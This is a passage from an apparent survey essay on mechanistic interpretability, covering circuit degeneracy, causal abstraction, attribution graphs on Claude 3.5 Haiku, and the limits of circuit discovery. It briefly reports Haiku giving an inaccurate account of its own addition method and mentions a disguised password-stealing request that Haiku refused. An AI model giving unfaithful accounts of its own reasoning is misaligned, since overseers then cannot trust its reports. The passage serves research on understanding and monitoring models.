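Artificial networks can differ in the same way. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained networks on modular addition and found two main algorithms. Some networks used the method that Nanda and colleagues described, which the study calls the Clock. In the other algorithm, the Pizza, the network averages the positions of the two numbers on the circle, which gives the midpoint of the line between them. Seen from the centre, the midpoint lies at half the sum of the two angles, or directly opposite, and doubling the angle gives the right answer in either case. On a circle where $w$ converts a number into an angle, the score for a possible answer $c$ is

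$$\left|\cos\!\left(\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

The first factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, and the second is the Clock's score. The distance is 1 when the two numbers are equal and close to 0 when they lie on opposite sides of the circle. In addition modulo 113, for example, 0 and 56 are almost opposite each other on the circle with frequency 1, so the distance is only 0.014. This circle then provides almost no information about the answer, and the network has to rely on other circles.

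Small changes in a network's design or random starting weights could determine which algorithm it learned, and some networks ran more than one in parallel. The Clock and Pizza algorithms both place numbers on circles and need particular frequencies, so a researcher who tested only for these features could mistake one for the other. They can be distinguished on a single circle, because only the Pizza's score depends on how far apart the two numbers are.

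### Counting the explanations of one network

These cases involve different animals or different networks. A harder problem arises if several explanations of a *single* network pass the accepted tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, call an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that passes. They tested for identifiability in networks small enough to check every candidate explanation.

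Their main example is a network with two inputs, two layers of three units each and one output. It computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1. They looked for its mechanism using the two methods common among interpretability researchers.

One way to identify a mechanism is to find a circuit first and then interpret it. Méloux and colleagues ran every possible circuit in the network on its own, and 85 computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret each unit in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that fit the unit's activations and the interpretations of the units feeding it. Each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543.

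One unit can fit two readings. Suppose a unit adds its two binary inputs, so its activation is 0, 1 or 2. The unit can be read as OR if any positive activation counts as "on", or as AND if only 2 does.

The other way is to start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. XOR can be built from simpler gates as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A". The two formulas give the same outputs through different intermediate steps. Méloux and colleagues took two candidate algorithms and searched for groups of units that matched their intermediate values. A match counted as perfect if changing the units always had the same effect on the output as changing the corresponding value in the algorithm. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

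As the networks' two hidden layers grew from two units each to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it began with algorithms. No network had exactly one interpretation of its circuits. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

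The number of explanations may overstate how much some of them conflict. The unit that adds its inputs stores a count, and "OR" and "AND" are both incomplete descriptions of that count. Méloux and colleagues allowed only readings with two values, so they couldn't describe it as a count. XOR also has only four possible inputs, so researchers have little evidence for telling rival accounts apart. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several gates at once, the number of explanations fell, though the decline levelled off after four gates. Cao and Yamins would expect a fall, since they hold that harder tasks have fewer solutions. But a language model is also far larger than these networks, and the number of explanations rose with network size.

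### Causal abstraction

The second set of tests comes from a theory called causal abstraction, which Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, present as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability. The theory makes precise what it means for a network to carry out a simpler algorithm. It requires a mapping, usually written $\tau$, from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if it makes no difference whether one intervenes on the network and then applies the mapping, or applies the mapping first and makes the matching intervention on the algorithm:

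$$\tau(\text{network after an intervention}) = \text{algorithm after the matching intervention}$$

Suppose a network adds three numbers, $x$, $y$ and $z$. A researcher thinks it first computes $x + y$ and that a particular group of units holds this partial sum. To test this, she runs the network on 4, 5 and 9 and records the group's activations, which should represent 4 + 5 = 9. She then runs it on 1, 2 and 3, replacing the group's activations with the recorded ones. If she is right, the network will answer 9 + 3 = 12. If the units hold $y + z$ instead, the recorded activations represent 5 + 9 = 14, and the network will answer 1 + 14 = 15.

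Both hypotheses predict the right sum on ordinary inputs, but the swap can distinguish them because it tests an intermediate step. Researchers repeat the test on many pairs of inputs and report the share of swaps that produce the predicted output, a measure called interchange intervention accuracy.

### When the mapping does the work

The mapping in that example was simple, since the researcher claimed that a particular group of units held a partial sum. The general definition allows much more complicated mappings. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if the mapping can be arbitrarily complicated.

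Suppose, for example, that every combination of three numbers produces a different pattern of activation in the adding network. A sufficiently flexible mapping can then work like a table that labels each pattern with the value of $x + y$ for that input. When the researcher changes the partial sum to 9 and keeps $z$ at 3, the mapping selects any pattern with those values, such as the one for 4, 5 and 3. The network answers 12, as predicted, but only because it can add 4, 5 and 3 by whatever method it uses. A table labelled with $y + z$ would also pass, so the test can no longer distinguish between the hypotheses.

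A flexible mapping can even match an algorithm to a network that can't do the task. Sutter and colleagues matched untrained language models with random weights to an algorithm for picking the right name, and achieved 100% interchange intervention accuracy.

Most researchers avoid this by allowing only linear mappings. They may stretch and rotate the space of activations and then swap some of the resulting directions, but they can't label each input separately, so the trick with the table no longer works. This restriction assumes that networks encode the relevant quantities as directions. That may be false of some networks, so researchers who insist on linear mappings could miss a real algorithm. If they allow any mapping, they will find algorithms everywhere. Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to decide how much complexity to permit between linear and arbitrary mappings.

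Limiting the mapping doesn't guarantee a unique explanation either. Méloux and colleagues used simple mappings, which assigned each variable to a group of units and each range of activations to 0 or 1, and still found matches for both algorithms.

### Rival circuits in language models

Researchers can look for several circuits in a language model that can do the same task, though nobody can list every circuit. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for a small set of connections that could choose between two names with every other connection set to zero. They then searched again with a penalty for reusing connections from the first set.

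The two sets contained 1,158 and 1,289 of the model's roughly 32,500 connections. Each favored the right name in every test sentence, but they shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of the distinct connections across both. Chen and colleagues then found 20 sets that worked well, and the number of connections common to all of them kept shrinking with each addition. One set had just three connections, and for any one of the three, another good set lacked it. Chen and colleagues distinguish this from backup heads, which become active only after damage. In their view, the model supports many mechanisms for the task in normal operation.

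One of their results makes this last claim less certain. When they removed the first set and ran everything else, the model chose the right name only 46% of the time, about what guessing would achieve, even though nearly all of the second set was still there. Either the 96 shared connections are very important, or the second set works only when the rest of the model is switched off. The experiment shows that GPT-2 contains several sets of connections that *can* do the task, but not that the intact model uses each of them.

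Yavuz found alternatives at the level of single units, in three models with between 1 and 1.7 billion parameters. The models answered riddles such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The answer is Scar, and the main character is Simba. Copying the activations of 12 units from the simpler question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" usually made the models prefer Simba. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 units. Among the riddles where copying all 12 changed the model's preference, two subsets with no units in common could each change it in 3 of 10 riddles for Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 for Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 for Gemma-3-1B.

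Such alternatives existed in 13 of 15 cases where the model had only slightly preferred the right answer, compared with 4 of 13 where it was more confident. Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the data, but the pattern makes sense. When a model is close to changing its answer, many small interventions can change it, so their success is weak evidence about how the model normally reaches the answer.

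### Are the rival circuits interchangeable?

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that circuits with very little overlap often carry out the same computation. (Niu also co-wrote the paper by Chen and colleagues.) They studied five models from the openly available Pythia family, with between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to continue a repeated sequence of unrelated words, the kind of task that induction heads perform. The researchers extracted 75 circuits in total, working separately on rare words, common words and several groups in between.

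Although the circuits looked specialised, connections that appeared only in the circuit for one group of words improved performance on the other groups almost as much as on that group, with 81% to 97% of the benefit carrying over. Circuits for different groups overlapped by 37% to 76% on average, and those for rarer words were larger in the four bigger models. Connections shared by at least three of the five sets of inputs were enough to close at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the fully shared core and the complete circuits, except in the smallest model, where the estimate was unstable.

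Even repeated searches with the same group of words gave different circuits. In the largest model, only about a quarter of the connections appeared in all three searches, yet each circuit worked equally well on the others' test data. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the search method returns one of many equivalent circuits each time.

They also checked that their method could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on the first word of the prompt. Under one rule the model copied from the prompt, and under the other it used a memorised table. Separate experiments confirmed that six of the models relied on different parts for the two rules. In these models, connections specific to one rule did not help with the other.

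Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, reaches the opposite conclusion about circuits in GPT-2 small. Mahale was interested in regulation because European law requires companies to document how certain high-risk AI systems work, and such a document is of little use if two competent analysts would write incompatible ones. The study used the same task of choosing between names and varied seven decisions an analyst must make, such as how to remove a connection and how to measure the effect of removing it. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit.

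Half the pairs of circuits overlapped by 4% or less. Mahale used a fixed procedure to turn each circuit into a short statement about where in the model the behaviour arises and how widely it is spread. Two analysts picked at random would have written different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement was that the behaviour arises in the early layers, followed by the statement that it arises in the late layers. The analysts would still have disagreed about location 27% of the time if their circuits had been the same size.

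Mahale also compared which sentences the circuits got right. Their average agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.015, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Knowing that one circuit got a sentence right therefore barely helped predict whether another would. Mahale takes this to refute the idea that the circuits are interchangeable.

The two studies measured different things, and each has a weakness on this point. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that pairs of circuits agreed on whether an example was answered correctly in 78% to 93% of cases. But circuits with high accuracy will agree often by chance. Two circuits that are each right 87% of the time, which is about the figure for the largest model, would agree on

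$$0.87^2 + 0.13^2 \approx 0.77$$

or 77% of examples even if their errors were unrelated. The agreement rate therefore doesn't show that the circuits succeed and fail on the same examples. The fact that connections carry over from one group of words to another is better evidence. In a further experiment, Bayat Makou and colleagues swapped activations between prompts with rare and common words, and the output followed the swap at least 94% of the time in the four larger models. This is good evidence that the model treats the two kinds of word alike, but they made the swaps in the whole model, so the result doesn't show that two extracted circuits follow the same steps.

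Mahale's result is hard to interpret because many of the circuits performed poorly. A third of them had only ten connections, and the smallest were right about 51% of the time on a choice between two names, which is too close to chance for them to count as rival mechanisms. Kappa also stayed below 0.05 for the large circuits, which were right about 95% of the time, but these made few errors to compare. The circuits also came from different methods of removing connections, and the values that replace the missing activations can affect which sentences a circuit gets wrong.

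The results may be compatible, because Bayat Makou and colleagues mostly kept one method and varied the words, whereas Mahale varied the method. Circuits found with one method could be close equivalents even if circuits found with different methods are not. Researchers could test this by running accurate circuits of the same size under the same conditions and checking whether they compute the same intermediate values.

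### Is degeneracy a failure of explanation?

A mechanist can reply that degeneracy is a fact about some systems, and that a good explanation should report it. If GPT-2 small has attention heads that take over when others fail, an account of how it picks names should include them, as Wang and colleagues' does. Physiologists can likewise explain breathing even though people can breathe through either the nose or the mouth.

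Multiple realisability is the idea that different physical arrangements can realise the same state or process. Pain, for example, might have a different physical basis in an octopus and in a human. Self-repair, in which a network shifts a computation from one pathway to another when someone interferes, suggests that something similar can happen inside a single network. This is a problem for using a causal account of one pathway to control the network, because acting on the account may make it false.

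A mechanist can include the backup pathways in the mechanism, but then has to find them, and they may vary with the input and with the part removed. This limits some mechanistic explanations in practice, but it isn't evidence that the network has no mechanism.

This reply works less well for the XOR network, because "the model can do it either way" makes sense for two pathways but not for two accounts that assign different operations to the same unit. Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers might accept several such accounts if each is good enough for prediction and control. They compare this to classical mechanics, whose Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations posit different things but predict the same results. Accepting several accounts is reasonable for someone who wants to steer a model, but it means giving up the claim that an explanation has found the network's actual steps,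 which is what Ayonrinde and Jaburi meant by explanatory faithfulness.

### Looking for the mechanism at a coarser level

Another reply is that rival circuits are versions of one mechanism, which researchers have described in too much detail. Hu and colleagues recommend treating the level of description as a hypothesis and looking for what stays the same as other things vary. They cite evidence that a circuit's algorithm can stay fairly constant during training and across models of different sizes, even when the heads that implement it change.

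The study of Pythia models supports this. A disproportionate number of the connections that appeared in every circuit came from previous-token heads, which record the previous word, and in the larger models also from induction heads. Saying that these models copy sequences with a previous-token head and an induction head describes what the circuits share and leaves out the connections on which they differ.

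A coarser description can also make an incomplete circuit look complete. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that accuracy in the largest model was low when they tested only the specific connections common to all the circuits, but rose by 85 percentage points when they kept every outgoing connection from the components involved. Many studies evaluate circuits in this second, more lenient way. The higher accuracy partly reflects connections that the search had left out of the circuit, so it doesn't show that the circuit was sufficient.

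Removing enough detail can make any two accounts agree. The rival accounts of the adding network agree that it adds three numbers, but that only restates its behaviour. A coarser account is still mechanistic if it predicts what intervening on the parts would do. The account of the induction head does, since it implies that copying should get worse if the induction head can't use what the earlier head recorded. Mahale's conflicting statements are already very coarse, and it isn't obvious what further simplification could reconcile "early layers" with "late layers" and still be informative.

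### Tests that can tell rivals apart

The most hopeful reply is that better experiments will rule out the rival explanations, and several of the cases above support it. Waiting for the finches to recover showed that they could sing without Nif. Replacing activations with values from other questions showed that Yavuz's 12 units were not storing capitals. A researcher can tell the Clock from the Pizza by checking whether the scores depend on the distance between the two numbers.

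Changing several parts together can reveal how they are organised. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment by Li and colleagues (2016) on mice that had to wait before making a movement. During the wait, an area on each side of the brain showed activity that predicted the movement. When the researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity quickly recovered, but when they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the wait ended. Either side could maintain the plan and restore it in the other, which silencing one side alone could not have established. A similar experiment on GPT-2 could remove several rival circuits at once. Bayat Makou and colleagues say that their evidence doesn't prove that a model has several independent pathways, and that only an experiment of this kind would.

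Researchers can't test every combination of components, because there are too many. GPT-2 small has 156 attention heads and MLPs in total, which can be removed in 12,090 different pairs and 620,620 different groups of three. To choose which interventions to try, Hu and colleagues advise researchers to state what operation a component is supposed to perform and then work out which changes would reveal it. Researchers also can't rely on simplicity to choose between explanations. Méloux and colleagues found that it did not single out one explanation in their networks, and they doubt that having one extra unit is a good reason to reject an explanation in favor of a completely different one.

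Some rival explanations may survive every test, and it is then unclear what they disagree about. For example, everyone can agree that a unit that adds two binary inputs has activations of 0, 1 and 2. Whether the unit is better described as OR, AND or a count depends on how the next layer responds to those values. "OR" is right if the next layer responds the same way to 1 and 2, "AND" is right if it responds the same way to 0 and 1, and "count" is right if it responds differently to all three.

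## Do explanations by circuits extend to large language models?

Most of the circuits that researchers understand well come from small networks doing one narrow task. Commercial language models are far larger and do many tasks with the same parts. In March 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a method for tracing how such a model arrives at a single answer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model released in October 2024.

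### A graph for one answer

Single units are often polysemantic, so Ameisen and colleagues train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to do the work of the model's MLPs using features that are easier to interpret. A sparse autoencoder only re-expresses activations, whereas a transcoder learns to predict what an MLP will put out, so it can take the MLP's place. Each feature reads the activations at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and all later ones. The predicted output at layer $\ell$ is

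$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W^{k \to \ell} a^{k}$$

where $a^k$ holds the activations of the features that read from layer $k$, and $W^{k \to \ell}$ holds the weights from those features to layer $\ell$. Training rewards the transcoder for matching the real outputs and penalises it for using many features at once. The largest one for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on each token (a word or piece of a word).

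A *replacement model* uses the features in place of the MLPs and keeps the original attention layers. For a small 18-layer test model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts. The test was demanding because Ameisen and colleagues used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence.

To study one prompt, the researchers fix the attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on the others, at their values from the original model's run on that prompt. They also add a correction wherever the features' output differs from that of the MLPs. These corrections guarantee that the adjusted model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, so the agreement is no evidence that the two models work the same way.

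With attention fixed, the input to each feature is a simple sum of contributions from earlier features, the words of the prompt and the corrections. The contribution of feature $s$ to feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ is the total weight of the direct paths between them. If $a_s$ is 4 and the weight is 0.5, then $s$ adds 2 to the input of $t$. An attribution graph is a diagram of these contributions, leading from the prompt to the output.

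The full graph for even a short prompt can have millions of connections, so a pruning algorithm keeps only the parts that most influence the answer. It typically removes about nine-tenths of the features and other nodes, which reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. Hundreds of nodes may remain, and researchers then manually group features with similar roles.

Given the words "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Haiku answers "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to favour "Austin". A shortcut from Dallas to Austin operates alongside these two steps. Lindsey and colleagues tested this account by changing the features' contributions in Haiku itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected those for naming a capital. When they replaced the Texas features with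 California features, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento", which a memorised link between Dallas and Austin could not explain.

The method can also reveal steps that aren't visible in the output. When Haiku wrote a rhyming couplet ending in "rabbit", features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active at the line break, before it had begun the second line. Changing these features affected the final word only when done at the line break. The researchers found features for planned words in about half the poems they examined. In the others, Haiku may not have planned, or the transcoder may have lacked features for the planned words.

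### How far the interventions support the graphs

A graph describes the replacement model, so by Craver's standards it is a how-possibly account of Haiku until someone tests it on Haiku. The interventions provide that test, but some of their results are weak evidence. To change a feature, the researchers hold the MLP outputs at their altered values up to a chosen layer, which guarantees that direct effects before that layer will agree with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore rely mostly on changes in Haiku's answers. The interventions also keep the attention patterns fixed, so they can't show whether changing a feature would have redirected attention.

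Ameisen and colleagues ran broader checks on the 18-layer model's graphs. When they removed one feature from the original model, the effects on other features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence the graphs predicted. They also made the same changes in both models and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects were fairly similar (cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the discrepancies grew from layer to layer. An attribution graph is therefore more reliable for a single step than for a long chain of steps.

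The labels on the graph raise another doubt. Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, argue that features, circuits and graphs are surrogates for a model, and that people can mistake abstractions supplied by the explainer for the model's own. Grouping features by hand creates this risk. Lindsey and colleagues reduce it by fixing their labels and groups before measuring an intervention's effects. The Sacramento result is good evidence that the "Texas" group does something like representing a state, although a different grouping might have passed the same test.

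### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for "about a quarter of the prompts we've tried". This figure is their own informal judgement. They present the published cases as successes that still capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

The most serious omission is attention. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later contains "Aunt" again, Haiku predicts "Sally", and the graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally". But the graph doesn't explain why Haiku attended to that word, which the account of induction heads does explain. Similarly, when Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph showed it copying the letter of the correct option, 1945, but not how it had recognised that option as correct.

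The corrections are another gap, because they affect other parts of the graph but nobody can interpret them. In one case, a user disguised a request for password-stealing software with scrambled spelling and capital letters, and Haiku refused. Almost all the nodes on the disguised words were corrections, so the researchers could not trace the source of the refusal. Such a graph is a mechanism sketch, but the corrections at least show where it is incomplete. The gap left by attention is easier to miss, because a graph can look complete without an account of attention.

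Attribution graphs also show only active features, but sometimes what matters is that a feature was *not* active. Haiku has features that make it more likely to decline to answer, and features for familiar people suppress them. To explain why it invents an answer about someone unfamiliar, researchers have to find out why the features for declining were inactive. They did this by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about a made-up "Michael Batkin", but they had to suspect the answer before they knew which prompts to compare.

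Finally, a graph explains only one answer to one prompt. To explain a general ability, researchers would need features that do the same job across many prompts. Ameisen and colleagues examined twelve prompts that Haiku completed with "during" and found no feature active in all of them. Features also became more specific as the transcoder grew, so a larger transcoder may match the model better but make general patterns harder to find. The weights between features are the same for every prompt, but many of the largest connect features that are never active together, so they don't affect behaviour.

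### How hard it is to find the smallest circuit

Better tools may solve some of these problems. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) ask whether any tool could find certain kinds of circuit efficiently. They study multilayer perceptrons and treat each neuron as a possible part of a circuit. A network with 100 neurons has $2^{100}$ (about $10^{30}$) subsets of neurons, and each extra neuron doubles that number. A problem counts as tractable if some method can solve it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the network's size, rather than exponentially.

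A *sufficient circuit* is a set of neurons that reproduces the network's output when everything else is removed. Their basic problem is to find one no larger than a given size, which they prove is NP-hard even for a single input. So no method can solve every case efficiently unless P = NP, which most computer scientists consider very unlikely. The table gives their results for a single input.

| Task | Result |
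|---|---|
| Find a sufficient circuit of limited size | Intractable |
| Find a small set of neurons whose removal changes the output | Intractable |
| Find a small set of neurons that transfers a behaviour when patched | Intractable |
| Find a small set of neurons that overlaps every sufficient circuit | Intractable |
| Count the sufficient circuits of limited size | Intractable |
| Check whether the output survives the loss of any few neurons from a chosen group | Intractable in general, but manageable if the group is small |
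| Find a sufficient circuit and one neuron it cannot lose | Tractable |
| Find neurons that respond to one set of inputs and not to another | Tractable |

Limiting the network's depth doesn't make the first five problems tractable. Accepting a circuit slightly larger than the smallest, or a method that succeeds only with high probability, doesn't help with the search for the smallest sufficient circuit either. Requiring a circuit to work on every possible input makes the problem harder still. Anybody can check a proposed circuit on one input by running it, but even checking it on all inputs is hard, because some untried input might break it. Adolfi and colleagues think this partly explains why circuits that look faithful on a test set often fail elsewhere.

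A common search method tries removing one component at a time and leaves it out if its removal does little harm. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) shows how such a search can end with unnecessary components still in place. In its toy network, six components feed an XOR gate ($\oplus$), which outputs 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. The first component computes $x_2$, the second and third both compute $x_1$, the fourth and fifth both compute $x_1 \oplus x_2$, and the sixth always gives 0. The whole network outputs $x_2$.

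Suppose the search has reduced the network to the first three parts. Removing any one of them changes the output, so the search stops. But the second and third cancel each other out, and removing both would leave the first part, which produces the network's output on its own. The second and fourth parts together also produce that output, since $x_1 \oplus (x_1 \oplus x_2) = x_2$, and neither belongs to the smallest circuit. Someone would have to test pairs, triples and larger groups to be sure of finding every such case.

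The tractable version requires only a circuit that works and contains at least one neuron it needs. An algorithm can find such a circuit by putting the neurons in any order and removing the first half. If the network still works, the algorithm removes more, and if the network fails, it puts some back. Because the full network works and an empty one doesn't, repeated halving finds a point where removing one more neuron breaks the circuit. With 1,000 neurons, this takes about ten tests. The resulting circuit may still contain many superfluous neurons.

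These theorems concern the hardest cases, and trained networks may not be among them. Adolfi and colleagues also prove that several of the single-input problems can be converted into satisfiability problems, which existing programs can often solve in practice despite the same theoretical difficulty. They doubt that real networks have a structure that makes the search easy, because current methods so often find unfaithful circuits, but they don't think the results should discourage researchers.

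Hadad and colleagues report some encouraging results, though their experiments did not include language models. They use verification software to prove that the outputs of a circuit and the full network, given the same input, stay close throughout a continuous range of inputs. They found circuits with this guarantee in several image-recognition networks, whereas tiny changes to the input could break circuits that researchers had checked only on samples.

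The theorems also give little reason to doubt attribution graphs, because Ameisen and colleagues don't look for the smallest possible circuit. They calculate each contribution directly and discard the weak ones. An explanation with a few unnecessary parts can still be useful, just as an account of the action potential can be useful even if it mentions an irrelevant ion. But if a regulator wanted proof that no smaller or different circuit could produce a behaviour, researchers might have no practical way to supply it.

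### Training networks to have simpler circuits

Developers can also change the network instead of improving the search for circuits. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). During training, they forced most of the transformers' weights to be zero, so that each unit connected to only a few others. They then pruned the models to find circuits for simple tasks, such as closing quoted text in a computer program with the right quotation mark. In the circuit for this task, one part detects quotation marks, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention head copies the type from the opening mark to the end of the text.

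The circuits from the sparse models were, on average, about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models with similar accuracy at predicting text. In Herbert Simon's terms, removing connections makes a network more nearly decomposable. However, models of the same size became less capable as their weights became sparser. Larger models improved this trade-off, but the researchers had not managed to keep circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, which is very small for a language model.

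*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), classes weight sparsity with other ways of building interpretability into a model, such as making its features or attention sparse. Success with these methods would show that some capable networks can be explained part by part, but the networks people already use might not be explainable this way, because ordinary training does not favor keeping a network's parts separate.

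### A web agent that invents buttons

Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) note in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* that most successful mechanistic explanations come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs. They tried several standard methods on an agent, a language model that acts repeatedly in an environment and receives the results. The agent was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has about 7 billion parameters, and it used live websites. At each step it had to choose from a list of possible actions, but 32.6% of its 2,071 actions were not on the list. When asked to find a particular car, for example, it tried to type into a search box that the page did not offer.

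Aghzal and colleagues first looked for components responsible for the model's invented actions. Greatly amplifying a single MLP could make the model produce invalid actions, but these were often gibberish, while the ones it invented without intervention were plausible. The best combination of changes to attention heads and MLPs corrected only 8.9% of the invented actions and spoiled 2.4% of the valid ones.

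Working at a coarser level was more successful. A linear probe, trained on the model's activations at the end of the prompt, could predict an invented action before the model had written anything. Its AUC was 0.80, meaning it gave a randomly chosen invented action a higher score than a randomly chosen valid one 80% of the time. Pushing the activations along a direction found by a similar probe corrected up to 85% of the invented actions and spoiled 7% of the valid ones. In 1,000 actions with the same mix of invented and valid ones, this would correct about 277 and spoil 47, while the best change to components would correct 29 and spoil 16.

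The direction gave the researchers control, but Krakauer and colleagues warned against mistaking this kind of control for understanding. When the researchers changed the list of actions from one text format to another, the probe became much less accurate and the correction much less effective. The direction evidently reflected something about the format as well as the tendency to invent actions.

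The setting also weakens the usual interventions. Patching requires two runs that differ in one controlled way, but an agent's choices change the pages it sees next. Aghzal and colleagues tried to create matching cases by deleting the action that the model had correctly chosen. The model then produced an invented action only 38% of the time, and the two runs soon became too different to compare. In about half the valid steps, the model had used the same page element before, so it could recover that element from its history when the researchers corrupted the list.

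This is one failure in one fairly small model, and the researchers did not build attribution graphs for it. Their sparse autoencoder was trained on ordinary text, so one trained on agents' activity might do better. The results still suggest that circuit explanations don't yet extend far beyond narrow tasks. Barez and colleagues, who survey the field much more widely, consider it unclear whether present methods are suitable and sufficient for the failures that matter most to AI safety.

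### Judging interpretability by its uses

Results like these have led some researchers to stop treating complete reverse engineering as the main goal. Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the study of modular addition and leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, argued for this change with his colleagues in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). They had made less progress towards full explanations than they had hoped, and they worried that researchers had too few ways to check whether an appealing explanation reflected real progress. They recommend choosing a measurable task that stands in for a real safety problem, then testing whether an interpretability method does better on it than simpler methods. Their team had found that sparse autoencoders did worse than ordinary probes at detecting harmful requests.

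Barez and colleagues treat this "pragmatic" approach and the "ambitious" pursuit of complete understanding as two of six research orientations. Lindsay warned that a mistaken explanation can be as satisfying as a correct one. The pragmatic approach has an advantage in such cases, because a monitor that misses harmful requests has failed even if the account of its features is convincing.

But success on a task can mislead. The direction that corrected Qwen's invented actions would have looked excellent to anyone who tested it with only one format. Practical tests are more informative when they include conditions the method's designers did not prepare for, and an account of the mechanism should help most in choosing those conditions. Craver valued mechanistic explanations partly because they help people see when a relation will fail, so a mechanist has little reason to object to such tests.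 The disagreement is about whether to keep working on explanations that have no measurable use yet.

### Results that would settle the question

A fairer test of attribution graphs would use randomly chosen prompts and a standard of success fixed in advance. Independent researchers could use each graph to predict how the original model responds to new changes, including changes many layers before the output. If the share of successful predictions held steady or rose from small models to large ones, and people could still read the graphs, this would be good evidence that the approach scales. If graphs had to grow almost as fast as the models to keep the same accuracy, Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument about compression would look much stronger.

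Explaining a model part by part also requires that the accounts of separate parts fit together. Researchers could test this by explaining how a model recalls a fact and how it follows a formatting instruction, then predicting its behaviour when one prompt calls for both. Repeated success would suggest that the parts interact weakly enough to study separately. If the predictions kept failing even with attention included and the corrections made small, that would suggest the parts interact too strongly.

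The failure of a circuit explanation would be most informative if a coarser account succeeded in the same cases, for example by predicting a web agent's invented actions on new websites and in new formats. Researchers would then have a reason to explain that behaviour at the level of the whole network, even if circuits still best explained how the same model continues a repeated phrase.

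## What must be added to a circuit, and is the addition still mechanistic?

An attribution graph can pass its tests and still leave much unexplained. One example is the graph that Ameisen and colleagues traced for Claude 3.5 Haiku completing "calc: 36+59=" with "95". It has two kinds of path from the numbers to the answer. One estimates the size of the sum. Features for the approximate size of each number feed a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which feeds a feature for sums near 92. The other determines the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 feed a "lookup table" feature for adding such a pair, which feeds features for sums ending in 5. The paths then combine, and "95" gets the highest score.

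Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it had got the answer. It wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. But the graph for that conversation contained the same features as the graph for the bare sum. They suggest that Haiku learned to explain its methods by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add in a different way. If so, its explanation would be poor evidence of how it adds, even if the explanation were true.

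The graph doesn't explain how an estimate of 92 and a final digit of 5 become exactly 95. It also doesn't show whether some other part of the model keeps track of a carry, what the lookup feature represents, or whether Haiku handles other sums the same way. Hu and colleagues propose five principles for answering such questions and warn that every conclusion depends on how researchers took their measurements. Researchers can apply the principles in any order and return to one when later results cast doubt on it.

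### Stating exactly what Haiku does

Hu and colleagues want researchers to specify a phenomenon precisely enough to know what kind of organisation its explanation has to capture. "How Haiku adds" is too vague because it could refer to answering 36+59 in one step, writing out the sum of two very long numbers, or describing a method for adding. Each of these may have its own mechanism.

Long sums look like a different phenomenon. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) found that every frontier model it tested did badly as the numbers got longer. Misaligned numbers and "close carry" errors together accounted for 87.9% of the errors by Claude Opus 4.1, 92.4% of those by Gemini 2.5 Pro and 62.9% of those by GPT-5. In a close carry error, a column adds up to 9 and the model carries anyway, or it adds up to 10 and the model doesn't carry. Each close carry seemed to go wrong independently with some probability $p$,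 so a sum with $n$ of them is correct with probability $(1-p)^n$. With $p$ at 5% and ten close carries, that is about 60%.

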